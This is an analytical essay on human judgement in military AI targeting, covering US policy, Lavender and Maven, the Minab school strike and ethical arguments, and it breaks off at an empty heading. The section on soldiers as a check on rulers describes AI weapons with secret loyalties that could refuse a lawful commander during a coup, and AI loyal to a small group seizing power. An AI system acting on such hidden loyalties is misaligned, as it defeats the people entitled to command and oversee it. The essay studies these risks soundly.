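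On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning operations. The approved mission, quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and "winning the cost exchange", and doesn't mention human judgement. This might mean little, since the Directive would bind the new command like the rest of the department.

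### Whether the Directive is still in force

The president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No confirmed report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version and presumably still in force, and the revision is either overdue or unpublished. The secrecy around the April targeting doctrine makes an unpublished revision more plausible.

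Senator Ruben Gallego had worried about the speed of the rewrite. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported on the letter and noted that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the Directive to specific weapons.

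Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Directive, so some members should learn of a revision even if the public doesn't. The 2025 act added annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision legally requires human judgement for conventional weapons, so the Pentagon can still rewrite its own standard.

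Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command much like Hegseth's. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the command would have its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. This deserves scrutiny because an organisation created to field weapons quickly would also help judge whether they are ready.

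Sources differ on whether Hegseth needs Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent reports that it requires a statute. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the special purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The November memo fits National Law Review's account, since it says the secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

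### Meaningful human control in Britain and elsewhere

Many other states and most campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Forty-two states, not including Australia, endorsed it in a joint statement at the UN talks in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional development website.

The phrase has no agreed definition either, but "control" suggests a continuing hold on the weapon, while a commander can exercise "judgement" once and have no further involvement. Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised the phrase in 2013, wanted human control over each individual attack. By that standard, the major would need to know enough about the valley to foresee roughly what the drone would hit, and two hours might be too long for that. Nobody would have to approve each shot, though, if the area and the time were small enough. The two standards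 differ most for weapons that search a wide area for a long time, and hardly at all for a gun that defends a ship for thirty seconds.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", and the ministry's more detailed rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight". The ministry has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them, which sounds stricter than the American position. But it is hard to say which weapons this covers, because Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of them. A House of Lords committee criticised that decision in 2023.

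China's position prohibits very few autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate with no human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves to go beyond what people expect. As written, a weapon seems to need all five features to be unacceptable. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and one that could be stopped would fall outside the category. China says that other autonomous weapons can be acceptable if they remain under human control. Its diplomatic papers don't show what the People's Liberation Army tells its own operators, and no Chinese equivalent of Directive 3000.09 is publicly known.

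### Nuclear weapons

Governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar pledge the same year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia joined neither that statement nor the British and French pledge.

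The wording of these pledges matters for officers in jobs like Stanislav Petrov's, who assess alarms for the people deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French pledges appear to cover that role. The statement by Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to use the weapons, so a state could comply with it while software alone judged the alarms.

American policy on this has also become less clear. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI, along with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which probably includes that ban. The law still contains a statement, in the 2025 defence act, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. This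 is weaker than a prohibition, but removing it would take an act of Congress.

A military can keep humans in the nuclear launch chain without allowing them to refuse orders. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch American missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force, which wanted the people who turned the keys to be reliable, removed him from the course and later discharged him.

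### Whether these texts protect an operator who says no

None of the American texts guarantees that an operator will escape punishment for overriding a machine or declining to approve its target. The closest provisions are the Directive's technical requirements. An operator-supervised weapon must let its operator terminate an attack before it does unacceptable damage, and the controls must include clear procedures for switching functions off. Anyone who uses these weapons must also follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A captain who stops an attack because she sees children is therefore using the weapon as its designers intended, and could argue this in her defence.

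But these clauses describe what the weapon must be able to do, and leave her superiors to decide when she may use those functions. If the major orders her not to touch the button, the ordinary law of orders applies, and it presumes that he is right. The June memorandum wouldn't help her in court, because it expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. The Directive doesn't treat restraint as the safe choice either. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

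An officer can most easily defend overriding the machine when no superior has yet adopted its proposal. Checking the output is then her job, and the doctrine's warning about over-reliance on AI supports her. Overriding the machine may still harm her career if her commander measures performance by targets approved per hour, which no rule in these documents forbids.

The US Army has a stronger rule on its firing ranges, where anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. A ceasefire on a range only causes a delay because there is no enemy, and no army would let every private halt a battle. But a narrower rule could work for strikes that aren't urgent. An operator who stopped a strike in good faith because the footage contradicted the label would have to report the reason at once and could not be punished for stopping. The major could still order the strike, but he would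 first have to look at the footage, and the log would show that he had.

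## AI targeting systems in recent wars

No armed force is known to publish logs of how often its operators stop a strike that software proposed. Public information about human review in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran comes mostly from officials defending their own side, companies that sell the systems, and anonymous people who have seen the systems in use. Officials have to stand by what they say, while anonymous officers can speak more freely but give accounts that outsiders can't check.

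### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed account of Israeli practice is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), which the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war.

They described Lavender as a program that learned the characteristics of known militants and then rated other residents of Gaza by how closely they matched. Lavender marks people, and another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation describes a third, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly alerts the military when a person marked by Lavender has gone home, often to his family.

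Abraham reports that early in the war, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why a person was listed or looking at the raw intelligence (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Abraham's sources said this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names.

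The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous officer describing what was normal for him. The 10 per cent error rate has a slightly better basis, but nobody outside the army has seen the sample. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover cites a Guardian report that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. At that error rate, 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though this is an inference from two separate claims and does not measure how many were killed.

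The Israeli military said its software is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In its statement to The Guardian, the military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. The claim that humans decide is compatible with the anonymous accounts, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made a decision.

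The broader denial is harder to accept. A week later, The Guardian described a recording of a 2023 talk in which a colonel in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how his team had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members in 2021. He also said people made the final decisions. The talk is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview because the colonel was describing his own team's work, but it concerns an earlier round of fighting.

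In December 2024 The Washington Post reported, again citing anonymous soldiers, that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. Even one piece is a stricter requirement than a quick check of the target's sex, so practice may have varied between units or over time. Neither report confirms the 20-second figure.

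### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Ukrainian pilots usually steer small attack drones by live video over a radio link. Jamming can break this link, and the signal also weakens as a drone drops behind trees or buildings. The last-mile autonomy described earlier lets the drone finish its attack without the link. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small onboard computer follows that shape in the camera image until the drone hits. Some units instead use drones that trail a long optical fibre, which jammers don't affect, so the pilot stays in control to the end.

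Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate does not come from a published trial, but an improvement is easy to believe when jamming causes most of the misses.

The pilot still decides whether and what to attack, but may lose the chance to reconsider. A drone flying at 72 km/h takes 50 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If a child runs up to the target truck in that time and the link is down, the pilot can't call the drone off. The pilot can't call off an ordinary drone that has lost its link either, but that drone will probably crash somewhere else. For the purpose of refusal, a drone that only tracks a chosen truck is therefore much like an artillery shell, since the pilot decides before giving up control.

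Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the American strike on an Iranian school. The comparison is limited, because a drone pilot usually sees the target live, while the people who planned the school strike relied on a record that was years old.

### Maven and language models in the Iran war

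American officials have been open about using AI to select targets in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained the main tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, at a Palantir conference. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes both men.

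Maven began in 2017 as a project to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. It now combines radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one display, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes munitions and a direction of attack. Stanley said it replaced "eight or nine systems" and let a commander identify a target and act on it in one program. Israel also uses Maven, according to five anonymous people cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

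The role of language models is less clear. Klare writes that Maven has incorporated Anthropic's model Claude since late 2024 and that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference matters because ranking targets also influences which ones people review.

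### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 120 days later, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting of what had happened.

Reported death tolls from the school strike range from just over 150 to 182. Amnesty International counts 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed. Iranian state media's figure is 168 people in total according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, but 168 children and 14 teachers according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

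The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image with brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

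Three anonymous people told CNN, whose account Aydogan summarises, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about old information and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. "It was obviously old info," one of the three said.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff they intended to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the military had still given no official cause by 22 November. A provision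 in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the report within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US government rejected the findings. The mission also said the Americans had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The anonymous American sources instead emphasise an old database entry. Both explanations could be true, but they imply that different people made different mistakes.

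### Whether AI contributed

Critics blamed AI in the days after the strike, but insiders who spoke to reporters in March mostly said it was not at fault. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled target lists over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

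Bloomberg later spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, all anonymous, and some said Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. The site was entered into Maven with the wrong classification, along with other potential targets, and was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

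| Claim | Best available source |
| --- | --- |
| US forces used Maven to help choose targets in Iran | Named officials |
| An American missile hit the school | Anonymous officials, the AP's reconstruction and the UN mission |
| The site had looked like a school for years | Satellite images |
| The main database still listed it as military | Anonymous officials, in several separate reports |
| Commanders set aside alerts about old data | Three anonymous people |
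| Maven recommended the site, and staff trusted Maven too much | Anonymous officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | No source |

AI therefore probably played a secondary part. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and Maven then helped move the mislabeled target through the targeting process much faster than before. Officials told Bloomberg that the tool had cut hours of work to minutes.

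Their account also suggests that some people at Central Command took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. The experiments described earlier didn't test this kind of automation bias, because they measured whether people accept bad advice. CNN's report describes nearly the opposite failure, in which commanders overrode a warning from the software. If both accounts are right, adding more alerts will help only if commanders have to answer them before they can approve a strike.

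### The arithmetic of review

How much a reviewer can learn about a target depends on the time available. No published manual lists what a reviewer can check in each interval, so the last column is an inference.

| Time per target | Time for 1,000 targets | What a reviewer could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | about 5.5 hours | The label, whether a person is male, and the date of the newest image or an attached alert if the screen shows them |
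| 5 minutes | about 83 hours | Whether a recent image fits the label, and what a public map shows at that address |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | Images from several years, local websites, the reports behind the label, and perhaps a call to the analyst |

Someone checking the target at Minab might have seen within 20 seconds that the imagery was old, and would probably have found the school within 30 minutes. Even an Iranian business listing mentioned it, according to Albergotti. People are harder to check than buildings, and half an hour with a man's intercepted calls may not show whether he is a fighter or only related to one.

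Suppose, for illustration, that software nominates 1,000 targets, that 100 of them are wrong, and that reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Wrong targets as a share of all approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |

The reported check on Lavender's targets, which was to confirm that the target was male, would belong near the top of this table. It catches cases where the program marked a woman, but never those where it mistook a male civilian for a fighter. Spending longer on the same check wouldn't help. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The table shows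 one way that could be true.

Careful review would also take fewer people than the 500 hours might suggest. The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 342 a day. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 171 hours a day, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon once had about 200 people working on civilian harm, according to Straight Arrow News. Central Command's team had ten members before Hegseth's cuts reduced it to one. Ten people could have spent 30 minutes on each of 1,000 first-day targets in a little over six working days, while one person would have needed about three months. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike, and the rules didn't require one to.

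### The military case for speed and precision

Commanders want speed because many targets move. A missile launcher may be gone ten minutes after it fires, so a 30-minute review could let it escape and fire again. Klare reports that US officials also see an advantage in striking faster than Iran can rebuild. Albergotti's sources say that AI currently helps most with unknown or moving targets.

The published evidence for this advantage is mostly a count of targets struck, which measures activity better than results. The White House said all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities. According to 72news.ru, by late November President Trump was considering new strikes to disrupt the recovery of Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, so the damage was evidently not permanent. That doesn't show that a slower campaign would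 have done better.

Speed is hardest to justify when the target is a fixed building and the attacker chose to start the war that day. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, made this point to Bloomberg. She distinguished planned targets from those that appear during a fight, and said that haste is harder to justify for a country that has not been attacked first.

The case that AI can improve precision is more promising. NDTV reports that the Pentagon's April targeting doctrine says AI may compare data from several sources to corroborate it, and that some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public maps. Since Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the system can now re-examine the intelligence behind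 a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Maven still can't correct the official database. Nobody has published results showing how many bad targets the new version catches, and Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned Albergotti of a continuing risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

### Whether anyone rejected a machine's target

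None of these accounts identifies an operator who rejected a target that software had proposed. Some operators must have done so, since checking whether Lavender's targets were male would be pointless unless officers rejected the women as targets, and Maven's users presumably don't strike everything on its lists. The closest to a recorded objection is the 2019 note in which analysts doubted a database entry, but they wrote it years before the war and it never reached anyone who could act on it.

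Such rejections, like officers' quiet refusals, leave little for reporters to find, even if they are common. Field reports can therefore show that a practice existed and sometimes how it failed, but not how often it worked.

The logs would help if they recorded how long each reviewer spent, which files they opened, and why they rejected a target. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the software is very accurate or that reviewers are barely checking its targets. To find out which, an army would have to compare the approved targets with what its forces later found on the ground.

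## Ethical arguments about delegating the decision to kill

Better logs could show how often human reviewers catch a machine's errors, but not whether a person should make the decision to kill. Opponents of autonomous weapons have four main arguments that a person should, based on blame for crimes, the dignity of the people killed, soldiers' capacity for mercy, and the danger of a ruler whose forces never refuse orders.

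All four rest on some contrast between machines and human soldiers. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller objects that such contrasts rely on an idealised human who sees clearly, reasons well and controls their anger. Heller, a professor of international law who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do.

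### Who is to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be called a war crime. His argument is roughly this:

1. An army can fight justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, we cannot fairly blame its designers, the officer who ordered its use, or the machine.
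3. So it is unethical to use autonomous weapons in war.

Autonomous weapons can create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a killing. The designers are hard to blame because they built the weapon to choose for itself, and nobody can punish a machine. Blaming the officer would sometimes mean holding people "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control", as Sparrow puts it in a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017).

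In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers that the military chain of command can solve the problem. Armies already hold officers responsible for things they did not do themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them as they should have.

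In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses this doctrine to define meaningful human control. He points out that commanders already control the operation as a whole rather than each pull of a trigger. An autonomous weapon should therefore let them understand what it can and can't do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. He imagines a tank-hunting weapon that misidentifies targets slightly more often than a human would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic, and put up roadblocks. Closer to a town, she might need to mark areas it may not fire on or have a person supervise it. If jamming could cut off supervision that the law requires, she would have to set the weapon to stop attacking when the link fails.

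This is good advice for using such a weapon, but it works less well as an account of blame. Suppose the major's drone, sent to hunt armoured vehicles in the valley, kills a farmer on a tractor. If the major knew that the drone would almost certainly attack tractors and sent it over farmland anyway, a court could convict him as it could for misusing any other weapon. The case is harder if he didn't know, but would have known if he had opened the test report. Miller would hold him liable for what he should have known. But Heller points out that command responsibility covers a failure to prevent or punish *crimes*, and a drone can't commit one. If nobody who programmed or used the drone had a guilty state of mind, there was no crime for the major to prevent. He would not be a war criminal, though his army could still discipline him for negligence.

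The requirement of knowledge is another difficulty. Miller concedes that a commander is not liable for a truly unforeseeable act, but says this can happen only the first time a weapon goes wrong. That is optimistic, because a complex system can go wrong in many ways, and one failure may not make the others foreseeable. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, its commander has little warning that it will also attack an ambulance. Miller also acknowledges that investigators may be unable to work out why an AI acted as it did. In that case, he says, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

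Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, thinks the requirement of control fits autonomous weapons so badly that the law should change. Commanders influence their soldiers' judgement through training, discipline and example, and the threat of prosecution gives them a reason to do it well. They can't influence software in this way when it arrives finished. Corn would therefore move liability to the officials who buy and field the weapon, if their review was inadequate and the failure was foreseeable. He admits the present doctrine can't support this, because procurement officials rarely command anyone.

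In the United States, the senior officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 would be obvious candidates for responsibility, but they can't know whether a major will later send a weapon tested in the desert over farmland. A workable rule would probably have to hold the officials responsible for how the weapon behaves in the conditions they approved, and the major for staying within those conditions.

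Heller accepts that there will be accountability gaps but denies that they are unique to machines. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake is grossly negligent. Heller also thinks that having many people involved can make it easier to find a culprit, since one of them may have known about the danger. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors can secure a commander's conviction without identifying the perpetrators, provided they show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under his control.

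Heller's example of a programmer is less convincing. The programmer knows that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, but the officer who activates it does not. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. That seems doubtful, because a person normally aids a crime that somebody else commits, and by Heller's account the officer committed none.

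Still, his comparison shows that Sparrow's first premise is too strong. If someone had to be held responsible for every death in a just war, armies could not use bombs that the wind might carry into a village. It is harder to dismiss the weaker premise that armies should not adopt weapons that increase the number of wrongful deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Whether autonomous weapons would do so is a factual question, and nobody has the data to answer it.

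### Dignity

Some opponents would reject autonomous weapons even if there were always someone to blame. They argue:

1. It is wrong to kill a person through a process that cannot grasp what a death is.
2. A machine cannot grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, the machine decides to kill.
4. So it is wrong to let autonomous weapons attack people, however accurate they are.

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful executions, wrote that a machine "without morality or mortality" can't do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill. He wanted a human to decide afresh each time.

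Critics mostly attack the third premise. Heller says that weapons apply targeting rules people gave them, so a human, not the weapon, has already decided to kill. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, defends a version of the dignity argument that draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, but concedes that its strongest form depends on thinking of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the moral question is whether the officer who sends it shows respect for the enemy's humanity. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

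The critics can cite many existing weapons as examples. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees the people it kills, and artillery crews sometimes fire into an area without knowing exactly who is there.

A defender of the dignity argument can reply that some of these practices are wrong too, since long use doesn't make a weapon ethical. This reply is consistent, but it extends the objection from autonomous weapons to much of modern war. The dignity argument also requires more than human approval of each target. It would condemn the 20-second reviews that an Israeli officer described in Gaza, even though a human approved each target, because someone who checks only that the target is male has hardly considered what the death means.

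Victims' own preferences provide little evidence against delegating the decision to kill. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites data from Yemen to argue that people suffer more when machines target them than when soldiers do. As Heller notes, the machines in Yemen were drones with human operators, so the data can't show that people mind autonomy in particular.

Heller admits that he can't refute someone who starts from the premise that dignity outweighs any number of lives saved. But many opponents don't go that far, and Sparrow himself has granted that the case for autonomous weapons would be strong if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops do.

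### Compassion

At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. The law allowed them to kill him, but after talking it over, they scared him away. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses the case, and Heller retells it.

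The argument from compassion treats this kind of restraint as valuable:

1. The law of war permits some killings that it would be better not to carry out, and commanders sometimes order killings that it forbids.
2. Pity sometimes leads soldiers to hold back in both situations.
3. Machines feel no pity.
4. So replacing soldiers with machines would remove a source of restraint.

The best reply is that emotions also make soldiers commit crimes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has designed software to keep weapons within the law, points out that a machine needn't have the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement, or the anger and frustration that battle produces. A machine also wouldn't kill to avenge a friend. Heller argues that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. My Lai supports both sides, because American soldiers killed villagers there and an American helicopter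 crew protected others.

Heller also offers figures, but they are less decisive than they look. By one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and pity can't prevent a killing that the soldier believes is justified. This limits how much good compassion can do, though another estimate he cites, for Afghanistan alone, is only 50%. He also cites a figure that about 90% of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy in combat. This doesn't show how often soldiers show mercy, because a soldier who fired in ten battles and once let an enemy go would count among the 90%.

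Heller's claim about unlawful orders has a similar weakness. He infers from the number of civilians soldiers deliberately murder each year that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out such orders than to disobey them. That number leaves out orders that soldiers refused, and it doesn't separate murders that commanders ordered from those that soldiers committed on their own initiative.

Replacing soldiers with machines could prevent the murders that soldiers commit in anger, but it would not restrain the people giving the orders. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, even when ordered to. That rule might stop a brutal captain, but a government planning a massacre could leave it out. The same government could not so easily find conscripts who feel no pity.

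### Soldiers as a check on rulers

That possibility leads to a political argument, which concerns force at home more than war abroad:

1. A ruler who wants to use force against the population needs many people to cooperate.
2. Some of them may refuse, and this risk restrains rulers.
3. Machines could do the work of soldiers while obeying one person or a small group.
4. So replacing soldiers with machines would remove a restraint on rulers.

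Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI. Open loyalty bears most directly on refusal. In a summary of the work, *AI-enabled coups*, they note that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous systems, but think competition could push them to adopt these systems before safeguards are adequate.

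A weapon secretly loyal to someone else would pose a different danger, because it might carry out every order in peacetime and then refuse its lawful commander during a coup.

Heller rejects the arguments from responsibility, dignity and compassion. The objection he finds most persuasive is that if machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers will die and voters in a democracy will have less reason to oppose a war. He points out that most weapons developed over the past century have had the same effect.

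Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, because fully autonomous forces might pursue military goals without compassion. They describe Stanislav Petrov's decision to report a false alarm as a kind of disobedience, and ask whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can allow for similar acts. They say that if disobedience would be too risky, one must ask whether anyone should build such systems.

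This is an argument for preserving human disobedience through arms control, though it is posed as a question and does not propose a treaty rule. Petrov is an awkward example, because he doubted an alarm and did not refuse an order. His case supports keeping people who can doubt a machine, but it is little evidence of whether soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd.

Soldiers can act as a check on a ruler even if most of them obey. Armies often do fire on crowds, and Xu Qinxian's troops went into Beijing in 1989 without him. But if a ruler needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only about 35%. If the ruler can replace anyone who refuses with a deputy who also has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance of getting ten who obey rises to about 90%.

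These numbers are invented, and research on defection suggests that real commanders watch one another. The check is probably strongest when whole units might refuse together. An army of machines under one loyal officer would remove that possibility.

The show notes for Davidson's interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, attribute the rarity of military coups in established democracies to resistance by citizens and soldiers. That is plausible, but few people in those countries attempt coups at all. The prospect of resistance may have deterred some people, while others may never have wanted to try.

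A more serious objection is that soldiers can also refuse to obey a legitimate government. In March 1920 rebel troops marched on Berlin, and most of the German army's senior commanders declined to use force against them, so the elected government fled. Keeping troops in barracks can look like restraint but still help those seizing power. Obedient machines might have defended the government better, if it controlled them.

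The law limits this danger by keeping the duty to refuse narrow. Xu's objection was mostly political, so the argument about rulers relies partly on refusals that the law does not protect. Anyone who makes that argument has to accept some risk that soldiers who might disobey a bad government will also disobey a good one. That risk may be reasonable, but an elected minister has reason to object to it.

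### If the machines became reliable

A weapon can reliably comply with the law or reliably carry out its commander's orders, but it cannot do both when an order is unlawful. The table separates the arguments that would fail if weapons reliably complied with the law from those that would still hold.

| Argument | If machines reliably obeyed the law of war | Does it depend on how often soldiers refuse or hold back? |
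| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Mostly fails, unless even one death with nobody to blame is too many | No |
| Dignity | Survives | No |
| Compassion towards civilians | Fails, as long as nobody can switch off the protection | Yes |
| Compassion towards enemy soldiers | Survives, because the law permits killing them | Yes |
| Check on rulers | Survives, because a ruler may be able to change what the machines obey | Yes, and on what rulers expect |

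The political argument would become stronger as machines became more reliable at obeying their commanders, because a ruler planning a coup would have little use for robots that often ignored orders.

A low rate of refusal would damage the argument from compassion more than the political argument. Compassion has to save enough people to outweigh those whom soldiers kill in anger or by mistake, and rare acts of mercy may not do that. The political check depends more on who refuses and whether others follow. It may work best when no refusal is needed, because a ruler who expects the army to refuse may never give the order.

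## International negotiations on autonomous weapons

Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons spend more time on whether the existing law of war restrains these weapons well enough than on the ethics of letting machines kill. Russia and the United States say the existing law is enough. Nearly a hundred other states want a binding treaty, but in November 2026 they failed to start formal negotiations.

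### Whether existing law is enough

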